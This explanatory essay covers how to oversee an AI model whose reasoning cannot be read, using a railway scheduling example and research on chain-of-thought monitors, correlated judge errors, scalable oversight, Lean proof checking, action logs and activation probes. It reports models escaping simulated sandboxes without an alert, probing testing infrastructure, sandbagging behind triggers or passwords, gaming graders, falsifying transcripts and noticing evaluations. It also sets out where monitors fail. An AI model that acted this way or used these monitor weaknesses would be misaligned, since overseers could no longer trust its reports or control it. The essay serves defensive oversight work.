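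Even so, the manager may learn more from the one-page report than from the 400 pages. The inequality is about what a text contains, and someone with unlimited time and skill would do at least as well with the original. But the manager has only an hour and can't read the shorthand. The older model uses its knowledge of railways and the shorthand to make the information in the 400 pages usable, though it adds nothing about what the new model did this week.

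An intermediary may also get more information if it can ask the system questions. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave a monitor the reasoning the models wrote in response. Detection improved, especially when the original reasoning had been short. It improved less when the monitor saw only the follow-up answers, so an intermediary should read the reasoning behind a reply as well as the reply.

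Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a limit on what reasoning text can add to a monitor's accuracy:

gain ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here Y is the property the monitor looks for, Z is the reasoning text, and X is the prompt. The gain is how much better an ideal monitor does when it sees the text as well as the prompt. The formula measures information in nats, about 1.44 bits each. If the text adds 0.02 nats about whether the model took a shortcut, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the text adds no information, even the most capable monitor can't benefit from it.

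A real monitor falls short of the ideal one for two reasons. The first, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, is that the monitor misjudges what the model is likely to do after writing a given text. The railway's older model might fail to predict that "low tier" will lead the crew to skip the tunnel. The second, elicitation error, is that the monitor would misjudge the result even if it were given that result, perhaps because its instructions don't explain which skipped inspections break the rules. Training the monitor on examples of the monitored model's work can reduce the information gap. A more capable monitor, more computation or clearer instructions can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem today, because current models have little ability to hide their reasoning inside ordinary text.

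In theory, a copy of the monitored model has no information gap, since it predicts the model's behaviour perfectly. But a copy is also the reader most likely to share the model's mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent, meaning that models often fail to correct errors in their own output even though they correct the same errors when they come from outside. An overseer who has to use a copy should therefore start it afresh and present the text as someone else's work.

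Adding monitors does not help much if the text they read lacks the evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) describes experiments that nudged models towards certain answers, either explicitly or by implication. An influence counted as detected if any of five monitor set-ups, based on models from three companies, flagged it. In two settings, the monitors together detected 88 and 62 per cent of the explicit influences but only 27 and 21 per cent of the implicit ones. The most likely explanation is that the models wrote little about the implicit nudges, although the five monitors could also share a weakness.

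### Three readers who are each right 90 per cent of the time

Suppose each of the railway's three readers is right 90 per cent of the time and a mistake at any step ruins the report. If their errors are independent, the manager gets a sound report about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This is slightly below the 76 per cent in the yes-or-no example, where two wrong answers sometimes cancel out.

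The readers' errors are rarely independent, because the same difficult passages confuse all of them. The effect depends on how the company uses its three readers. In a chain, all three have to be right, whereas in a panel each reads the original separately, and the company misses a problem only if all three miss it.

| How the errors overlap | Chain: all three are right | Panel: all three miss the problem |
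|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 70% | 0% |
| Independent | 73% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 78% | 3.1% |
| Always on the same cases | 90% | 10% |

The third row assumes that the readers share a single outcome in 30 per cent of cases and err independently in the rest, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.3. This overlap makes the chain look better, because the same number of errors spoils fewer reports. But the panel misses about 30 times as many problems as it would if the errors were independent.

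Experiments suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

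Kim and colleagues also used models' own answers to mark other models. The markers gave too much credit to less accurate models, because they accepted errors they shared, and too little to more accurate ones, because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. The railway's older model could likewise report a good decision as a mistake when the new model based it on knowledge the older one lacks.

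Correlated errors reduce the number of independent opinions in a panel:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained this result for nine leading models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. However many such judges joined, the panel could not exceed 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for products in online shops, report similar losses.

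| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The panel did no better than its best member on one set of questions and worse on two others. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge, so a panel can still be worth having. But an auditor who reports that "nine models agreed" is giving the manager little more evidence than two independent opinions would provide.

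The obvious remedy is to choose readers from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and r is the correlation between their errors. For error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, false agreement is 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent and 5 per cent if they overlap as much as possible.

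In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, that would reduce false agreement from about 2.9 to 2.2 per cent. Halving the first model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce it to 2.0 per cent. In the measured data, mixing families changed false agreement by less than one percentage point, and in the other version it made things slightly worse. Reading internal states did not make the errors more independent. The rate of false agreement was 9.1 per cent for linear probes and 13.3 per cent for the models' written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate.

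These results come mostly from short questions with clear answers. Models' errors could overlap more or less when they read long reasoning texts, so an overseer should measure the overlap on the actual task. The results do suggest looking first for an accurate reader and second for one from a different developer.

### How far apart the two models can be

OpenAI tested many monitors on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors did better, and those that could reason improved with more computation. In a second test, on o4-mini, monitors benefited more from extra computation if they could see the reasoning text than if they saw only actions and answers. A company limited to a weak monitor can therefore make up some of the difference by letting it reason for longer, provided the monitor can see the reasoning text. OpenAI's summary reports the direction of these effects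 but no figures, so it does not show how large a gap extra computation can close.

The gap in ability between agent and monitor matters most when the monitor cannot see any of the agent's reasoning. Researchers gave agents an ordinary software task with a small extra task mixed in, and had monitors look for work that was not part of the main task. They measured each model's ability by its time horizon on software tasks. The more the agent's horizon exceeded the monitor's, the more often the monitor missed the extra task. When GPT-5 was the agent, seeing its reasoning raised the monitors' average detection rate from 52 to 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise was only from 72 to 78 per cent. The monitors had less room to improve with Claude, but they also saw only summaries of its reasoning, which can leave out details a monitor needs.

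The monitors in this experiment often detected an odd action and then classified it as harmless. If an intermediary reports only its verdict, people won't see these cases, so the railway's manager should also see the odd actions that the intermediary dismissed. The test used only six main tasks and nine extra ones, and the monitors had no special training, so the exact rates could easily change.

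Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had models of different strengths play four games, with one model as the overseer and another as its opponent. They measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher, a lead that should win a player ten games out of 11.

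| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is the secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. More capable judges did clearly better in debate, but in the code game, greater ability helped models plant a working flaw much more than it helped them find one.

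These estimates allow for intermediate steps. A trusted model first oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities. The chance of success at one step is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's lead in the game.

Suppose the new model is 400 points ahead of the most capable model the railway trusts. If overseeing is as hard as escaping oversight, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Adding a model halfway between them gives two steps of 200 points each. Each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the task favours the overseer by 300 points, one step succeeds 36 per cent of the time, two steps 41 per cent and three steps 38 per cent. Extra models therefore help only when overseeing is easier than escaping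 oversight, and even then adding too many lowers the chance of success.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on each other in ways that increase or reduce the errors. They also told the models to play the opponent, and each game tested only one step. The figures are better for comparing tasks than for predicting how often a particular monitor will succeed.

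### Training models to close the gap

A company can also try to narrow the gap through training. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied weak-to-strong generalisation, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises as the question of whether a strong model can surpass a weaker one after training on the weaker one's labels. It often can, because even imperfect labels can bring out abilities the strong model already has. To get a better reader, the railway could have its older model label thousands of passages and then train a stronger model on those labels. However, the stronger model may also learn the older model's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* links greater similarity between two models to smaller gains when one trains the other, and models are becoming more alike.

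In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model to write text that a weaker one can check. In their prover-verifier game, the strong model, or prover, writes solutions, and the weaker verifier learns to reject wrong ones, including those a prover has written to mislead it. The prover also learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. A developer still has to test whether people find the result clear, because a person may not be able to follow text that a small model can check.

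More recent work applies the idea to reasoning text. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict:

reward = ln(probability of the answer given its own reasoning / average probability of the answer over 16 reasoning texts for the same question)

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, but an average of 0.2 across the 16 texts. The reward is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, before adjustments for length and scale. If the reasoning would fit any answer, the two probabilities are about equal and the reward is close to zero. The reward needs no labels for good or bad behaviour. In the experiments, it kept reasoning informative even when the training also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor.

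The method ties the text to the answer, but not necessarily to what an overseer wants to know. The text could show in detail how a model calculated a schedule and still leave out why it gave one tunnel a low priority. The method also puts training pressure on the reasoning text, which many researchers want developers to avoid. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a similar training objective. Before a company relies on any such method, it should test the trained model with readers who took no part in the training, in case the model's text suits only one monitor.

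### Choosing, testing and replacing an intermediary

The railway should compare candidates on cases with known answers. Suppose its engineers prepare 200 extracts from the new model's work, each 20 pages long. In half of them, the model broke a company rule by skipping an inspection to keep trains on time. Safety managers get ten minutes per extract to decide whether the model broke the rule.

| What the managers see | Correct decisions |
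|---|---|
| The instructions and the schedule | 104 (52%) |
| The 20 pages of reasoning | 116 (58%) |
| A report from candidate A | 150 (75%) |
| A report from candidate B | 162 (81%) |

Engineers who spend a full day on each extract get 178 right, or 89 per cent. Both candidates make the text much more useful to the managers, but managers using B's reports still score 8 points lower than the engineers. The difference between A and B could be chance, so the company might reasonably choose between them on cost or past experience. As with any monitor, it should also look at missed violations and false alarms separately.

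Choosing between candidates by how clear their reports are would be a mistake. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats a monitor's detection rate as the measure that matters most, because a model's reasoning text can score well on every indicator of quality while monitors still miss what the model does. The same caution applies to the text an intermediary writes.

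If the company uses a chain, it can find the weakest step by replacing one reader at a time with an expert. Suppose the whole chain is right 73 per cent of the time. If the three readers were equally good and erred independently, replacing any one with a perfect expert would raise this to 81 per cent. If an expert instead raises it to 86 per cent in the first position and only 75 in either of the others, the first reader most needs improvement. The company should also try removing each step, since a shorter chain has fewer steps where information can be lost.

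Once the system is in use, the company no longer has known answers to test against, but it can still check for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A reader that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and two readers that both do so must share an error. The company can count these cases without knowing the right answers. In the harder datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, but contradictions alone proved errors in only 2 to 11 per cent. The remaining errors were consistent, so this check cannot detect them, and a low count does not prove that the readers are reliable.

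The company should repeat the full test whenever the new model or any of its readers changes. If detection falls on new test cases, that is a reason to retrain the intermediary or look for another. Before switching, the railway can run the old and new intermediaries side by side for several weeks and have people examine the cases where they disagree. People should also examine some cases where they agree, because both may have made the same error. They could start with the cases where the readers were least confident. Gorbett and colleagues found that low confidence was a fairly good sign of shared error when the claims resembled the readers' training data, but their methods for finding such errors worked much less well on unfamiliar material.

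The railway should keep the new model's 400 pages along with the one-page reports. If an accident raises a question that the old intermediary never considered, the one-page report may not contain the answer, but a better reader can look for it in the original.

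## Checking what can be checked without a translation

Even if no person or model can read the railway's 400 pages, the safety manager can still learn a lot about the new model's work. The company's rules might require crews to inspect every stretch of track at least once every 28 days and forbid any crew to work more than ten hours a day. A short program can check the model's schedule against both rules, whatever reasoning produced it.

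The same program couldn't confirm a claim that no cheaper schedule would satisfy the rules, because there are too many possible schedules to try. The model would have to supply a proof, which a computer could check even if the manager couldn't follow it.

### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof sets out every step in enough detail for someone to check it against the basic rules of logic. People could do this by hand in theory, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), but a formal proof has so many steps that people generally use a computer.

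A toy example shows what the computer does. Let S(n) be the number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Addition has two rules:

Rule A: a + 0 = a

Rule B: a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then goes like this:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) | Definition of 2 |
| 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) | Rule B |
| S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) | Definition of 1 |
| S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) | Rule B |
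| S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) | Rule A |
| S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4 | Definitions of 3 and 4 |

The checker only compares the pattern in each line with the reason beside it, which takes no understanding of numbers. If the line citing rule A had ended in S(2), the patterns would not match and the checker would reject the proof. The result would be the same whether the author was a person or a machine, honest or dishonest.

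Lean, a widely used proof checker, has many more rules but works on the same principle. A small core program called the kernel checks the steps. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used Lean for what was probably the longest proof in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in succession gives a transformation in the collection, and each can be reversed by one in the collection. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem classifies each of them as a member of one of 18 infinite families or as one of 26 exceptions.

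The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading those lines at one per second, eight hours every working day, would take about six years, but nobody has to because Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

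The kernel was also stricter than the proof's human readers had been. Most of the problems were minor, such as misprints, but 34 departures from the published record were more notable, and Axiom had to resolve them. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

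### What people still have to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. For the classification of finite simple groups, this is much less work than reading the proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem in a few lines of Lean, which assume that a group G is finite and simple and then list what G can be.

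Each term in those lines has its own definition, and a mistake in one can make the theorem worthless. If someone defined "simple" so that no group qualified, the theorem would be true but would not apply to any group. So a reader has to check every definition the statement depends on, including those of the 26 exceptions, but not the definitions used only in the proof.

The reader also has to know what the proof assumes. Van Doorn wanted to state theorems without proving them, so the project included an assumption, openly labelled "omitted", that makes Lean accept any statement. That was reasonable for a catalogue of theorems, but a proof that an AI agent submits as finished work would establish nothing if it relied on such an assumption. Lean can list a proof's assumptions on request, so this check is quick.

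*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files built to show the difference between these checks. All seven compile, but five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one treats 1 as a prime number. Listing the assumptions and enforcing strict rules about them exposes two of the six false results, and a further automated check rejects another. The other three pass every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel, and only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will catch them.

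Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs to be tested before anyone relies on it. AI systems sometimes exploit flaws in whatever grades them, and Lean has had a bug that could let a false result through. Lean checks are still worth having. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Three of the papers turned out to contain a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

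Proof checking is unusual among oversight methods because its results do not become less certain as the system that produced the proof becomes more capable or harder to read. People may later find a simpler proof that they can understand, but they can rely on the result before then. The overseer still has to keep the statement, the definitions and the checker where the monitored model cannot change them.

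A correct proof also doesn't show how the model behaved while finding it. Lean would still accept the proof if the agents had broken into another company's computers to finish sooner. And few of the things people want from an AI system can be stated formally. The railway can state its 28-day rule exactly, but not that the model should use good judgement about bridges.

### What a record of actions shows

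The overseer can find out how the model behaved through action-only monitoring, which means watching the commands the model runs, the files it changes, the connections it opens and the results it delivers, without reading its reasoning.

This works best when the harmful action has no innocent explanation. The railway's model has no reason to log in to the signalling system, so one attempt is enough to justify an alarm. UK AISI gives a real example from a test of hacking ability that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and people could tell that the model had gone too far without knowing what it had been thinking.

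An ordinary-looking action is much harder to judge. If the model leaves a tunnel out of this week's schedule, it may have good evidence that the tunnel is safe, it may have made a mistake, or it may be saving money by putting passengers at risk. The record of its actions is the same in all three cases.

A model's actions also don't show whether it is unable to do something or is holding back. Suppose the railway tests the model on 100 photographs of cracked rails, and it finds 60 of the cracks. An honest model that can't find any more could produce the same result as a much better one that wants to seem harmless. The company could train a copy briefly on a few correct answers. If the copy then found 95 cracks in new photographs, the original could probably have found that many all along. If the copy still found 60, the company would have learned much less, because the training might have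 failed to bring out the ability.

Slow harms are also difficult to catch because each change can be too small to set off an alarm. Suppose crews inspect a bridge every 30 days, and the model lengthens the interval by 1 per cent each week. An alarm triggered by a weekly change of 5 per cent will never sound, but after a year the interval will be about 50 days. The railway can catch this by comparing each schedule with the one from a year earlier as well as with last week's. But it has to think of making that comparison, and if the model spreads small changes over many bridges, the change at any one bridge might be too small to notice.

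Some actions also contain language, so a monitor can see that one agent sent another a large file without knowing what was in it. A record is useful only if it is genuine. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified some of their transcripts, so the railway should keep its logs on a computer that the model cannot write to.

Taylor describes action-only monitoring as a floor for oversight that is not sufficient on its own. If models' reasoning becomes unreadable, overseers will depend more on this monitoring, and UK AISI's results from December 2026 suggest that it is getting weaker.

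The institute had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. According to 凤凰网, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the least protected sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The figure for the newest model in the tests, known only by the code name DERWENT, was 32 per cent.

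These percentages do not measure the chance of an escape in ordinary use, because the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off and told it to try to escape. The 45 per cent also excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64 per cent of its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16 of every 100 runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every case where escaping required the most complex actions. The institute concludes that monitoring still helps when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

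### Detecting a property that nobody can describe

A linear probe can be trained on labelled examples without a definition of what it should detect. Suppose the railway has saved the new model's activations from two years of decisions to postpone an inspection. In 400 cases, a crew later found a dangerous fault, and in several thousand others the track was sound. The company can train a probe to tell these two groups apart. If the probe works on new decisions, it can flag risky ones even though no engineer can say what they have in common.

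The labels in this example come from the track, so nobody had to read the model's reasoning to make them. Labels can also come from an experiment, as they did for the probe that detected a hint's influence on a model's answer. Either way, the overseer has to check that the probe has not learned something irrelevant, such as which postponements were on an old line.

Companies already use probes in products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the ones that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two:

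- if the probe's score is low, let the request through
- if the score is high, flag it
- if the score is in between, ask the language model

The language model decided only 8 per cent of cases, and the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

The probes were less reliable on inputs unlike their training examples, particularly long ones. A simple probe averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose 20 tokens in a request score 10 each and the rest score zero. The average is 1 in a request of 200 tokens but 0.01 in one of 20,000, which is too low to trigger a warning. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem with probes that use the highest scores instead of the average. Other differences from the training examples were harder to handle, and their methods did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their requests.

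In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) went further with a probe that reads both the user's requests and the model's own work. The probe is a small network that carries information from one token to the next, so its score can reflect earlier parts of the conversation. It caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for a language model that read the text. Both were set to flag at most 5 per cent of a collection of harmless conversations chosen to be challenging. Running the probe on a separate chip slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6 per cent.

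The probe, which reads only numbers, did better than a monitor that reads English, but it learned from more than a million labelled passages. The labels came from a language model that read each conversation and answered a series of questions about a written policy. Passages got no label if the answers left doubt. If no model could read the text, Alfano and colleagues could not have made the labels in this way. A company that wants probes for a system with an unreadable language should therefore collect labels while it can still read the system's language, or get them from outcomes and experiments.

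Both of these probes are meant to detect a well-known kind of misuse with plenty of examples, but a new kind of misbehaviour may have none. If it occurs once in 100,000 runs, collecting 300 examples would take about 30 million runs and some other way of recognising each case. Until then, a low score from an existing probe is no evidence that the new behaviour is absent.

Researchers can try to get around the shortage by creating the behaviour on purpose. UK AISI did this with deliberate underperformance, and its probes at first did well on models instructed to underperform. The institute then trained some models to underperform when they saw a hidden trigger and others to underperform until they were given a password. The probes were less accurate on these models, though the drop varied by model. A probe that works on staged behaviour may therefore fail when the same behaviour arises in another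 way.

### Which questions need which evidence

The railway's auditor can answer some questions about the model without understanding any of its language, but not all of them.

| Question | Evidence that needs no translation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did it do the task? | A proof checker, or a program that tests the result | Whether the formal statement or the tests captured what people wanted |
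| Did it break a rule? | Records of its actions, and probes for violations with labelled examples | Violations that look like normal work, build up slowly or are of a new kind |
| Why did it act? | Repeated runs with one fact changed | The motive, and any influence that nobody thought to test |
| What will it do elsewhere? | Tests in varied conditions, and limits on its access | Conditions unlike the tests, including those in which it believes nobody is testing it |

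A translation would help most with finding out why a model acted. Without one, the auditor can change the cost of closing the tunnel and see whether the model now schedules an inspection. If it does, cost influenced the decision, but the auditor still can't tell whether the model was trying to save the company money or to win approval from a manager who likes small bills. OpenAI thinks reading a model's reasoning may help reveal its goals and values as well as its reasons for acting.

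Predicting what the model will do outside the test is difficult even with a good translation. Without one, the auditor also cannot tell by reading the model's reasoning whether it suspects a test. 凤凰网 describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 per cent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. UK AISI could count those runs because it could read what the model wrote.

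Limits on access are more dependable because they don't rely on predicting the model's choices. A model that cannot reach the signalling system cannot change a signal. But the railway has to confirm that the limit holds, and the limit does not prevent harm the model can do through the schedules it is allowed to write.

For those schedules, the auditor can compare the model's decisions in tests with its decisions in real work. If the model postpones 2 per cent of bridge inspections during tests and 9 per cent in comparable ordinary weeks, the tests were a poor guide to its behaviour. The manager can learn that by counting postponements, and can send crews to the bridges before anyone has worked out why the rates differ.
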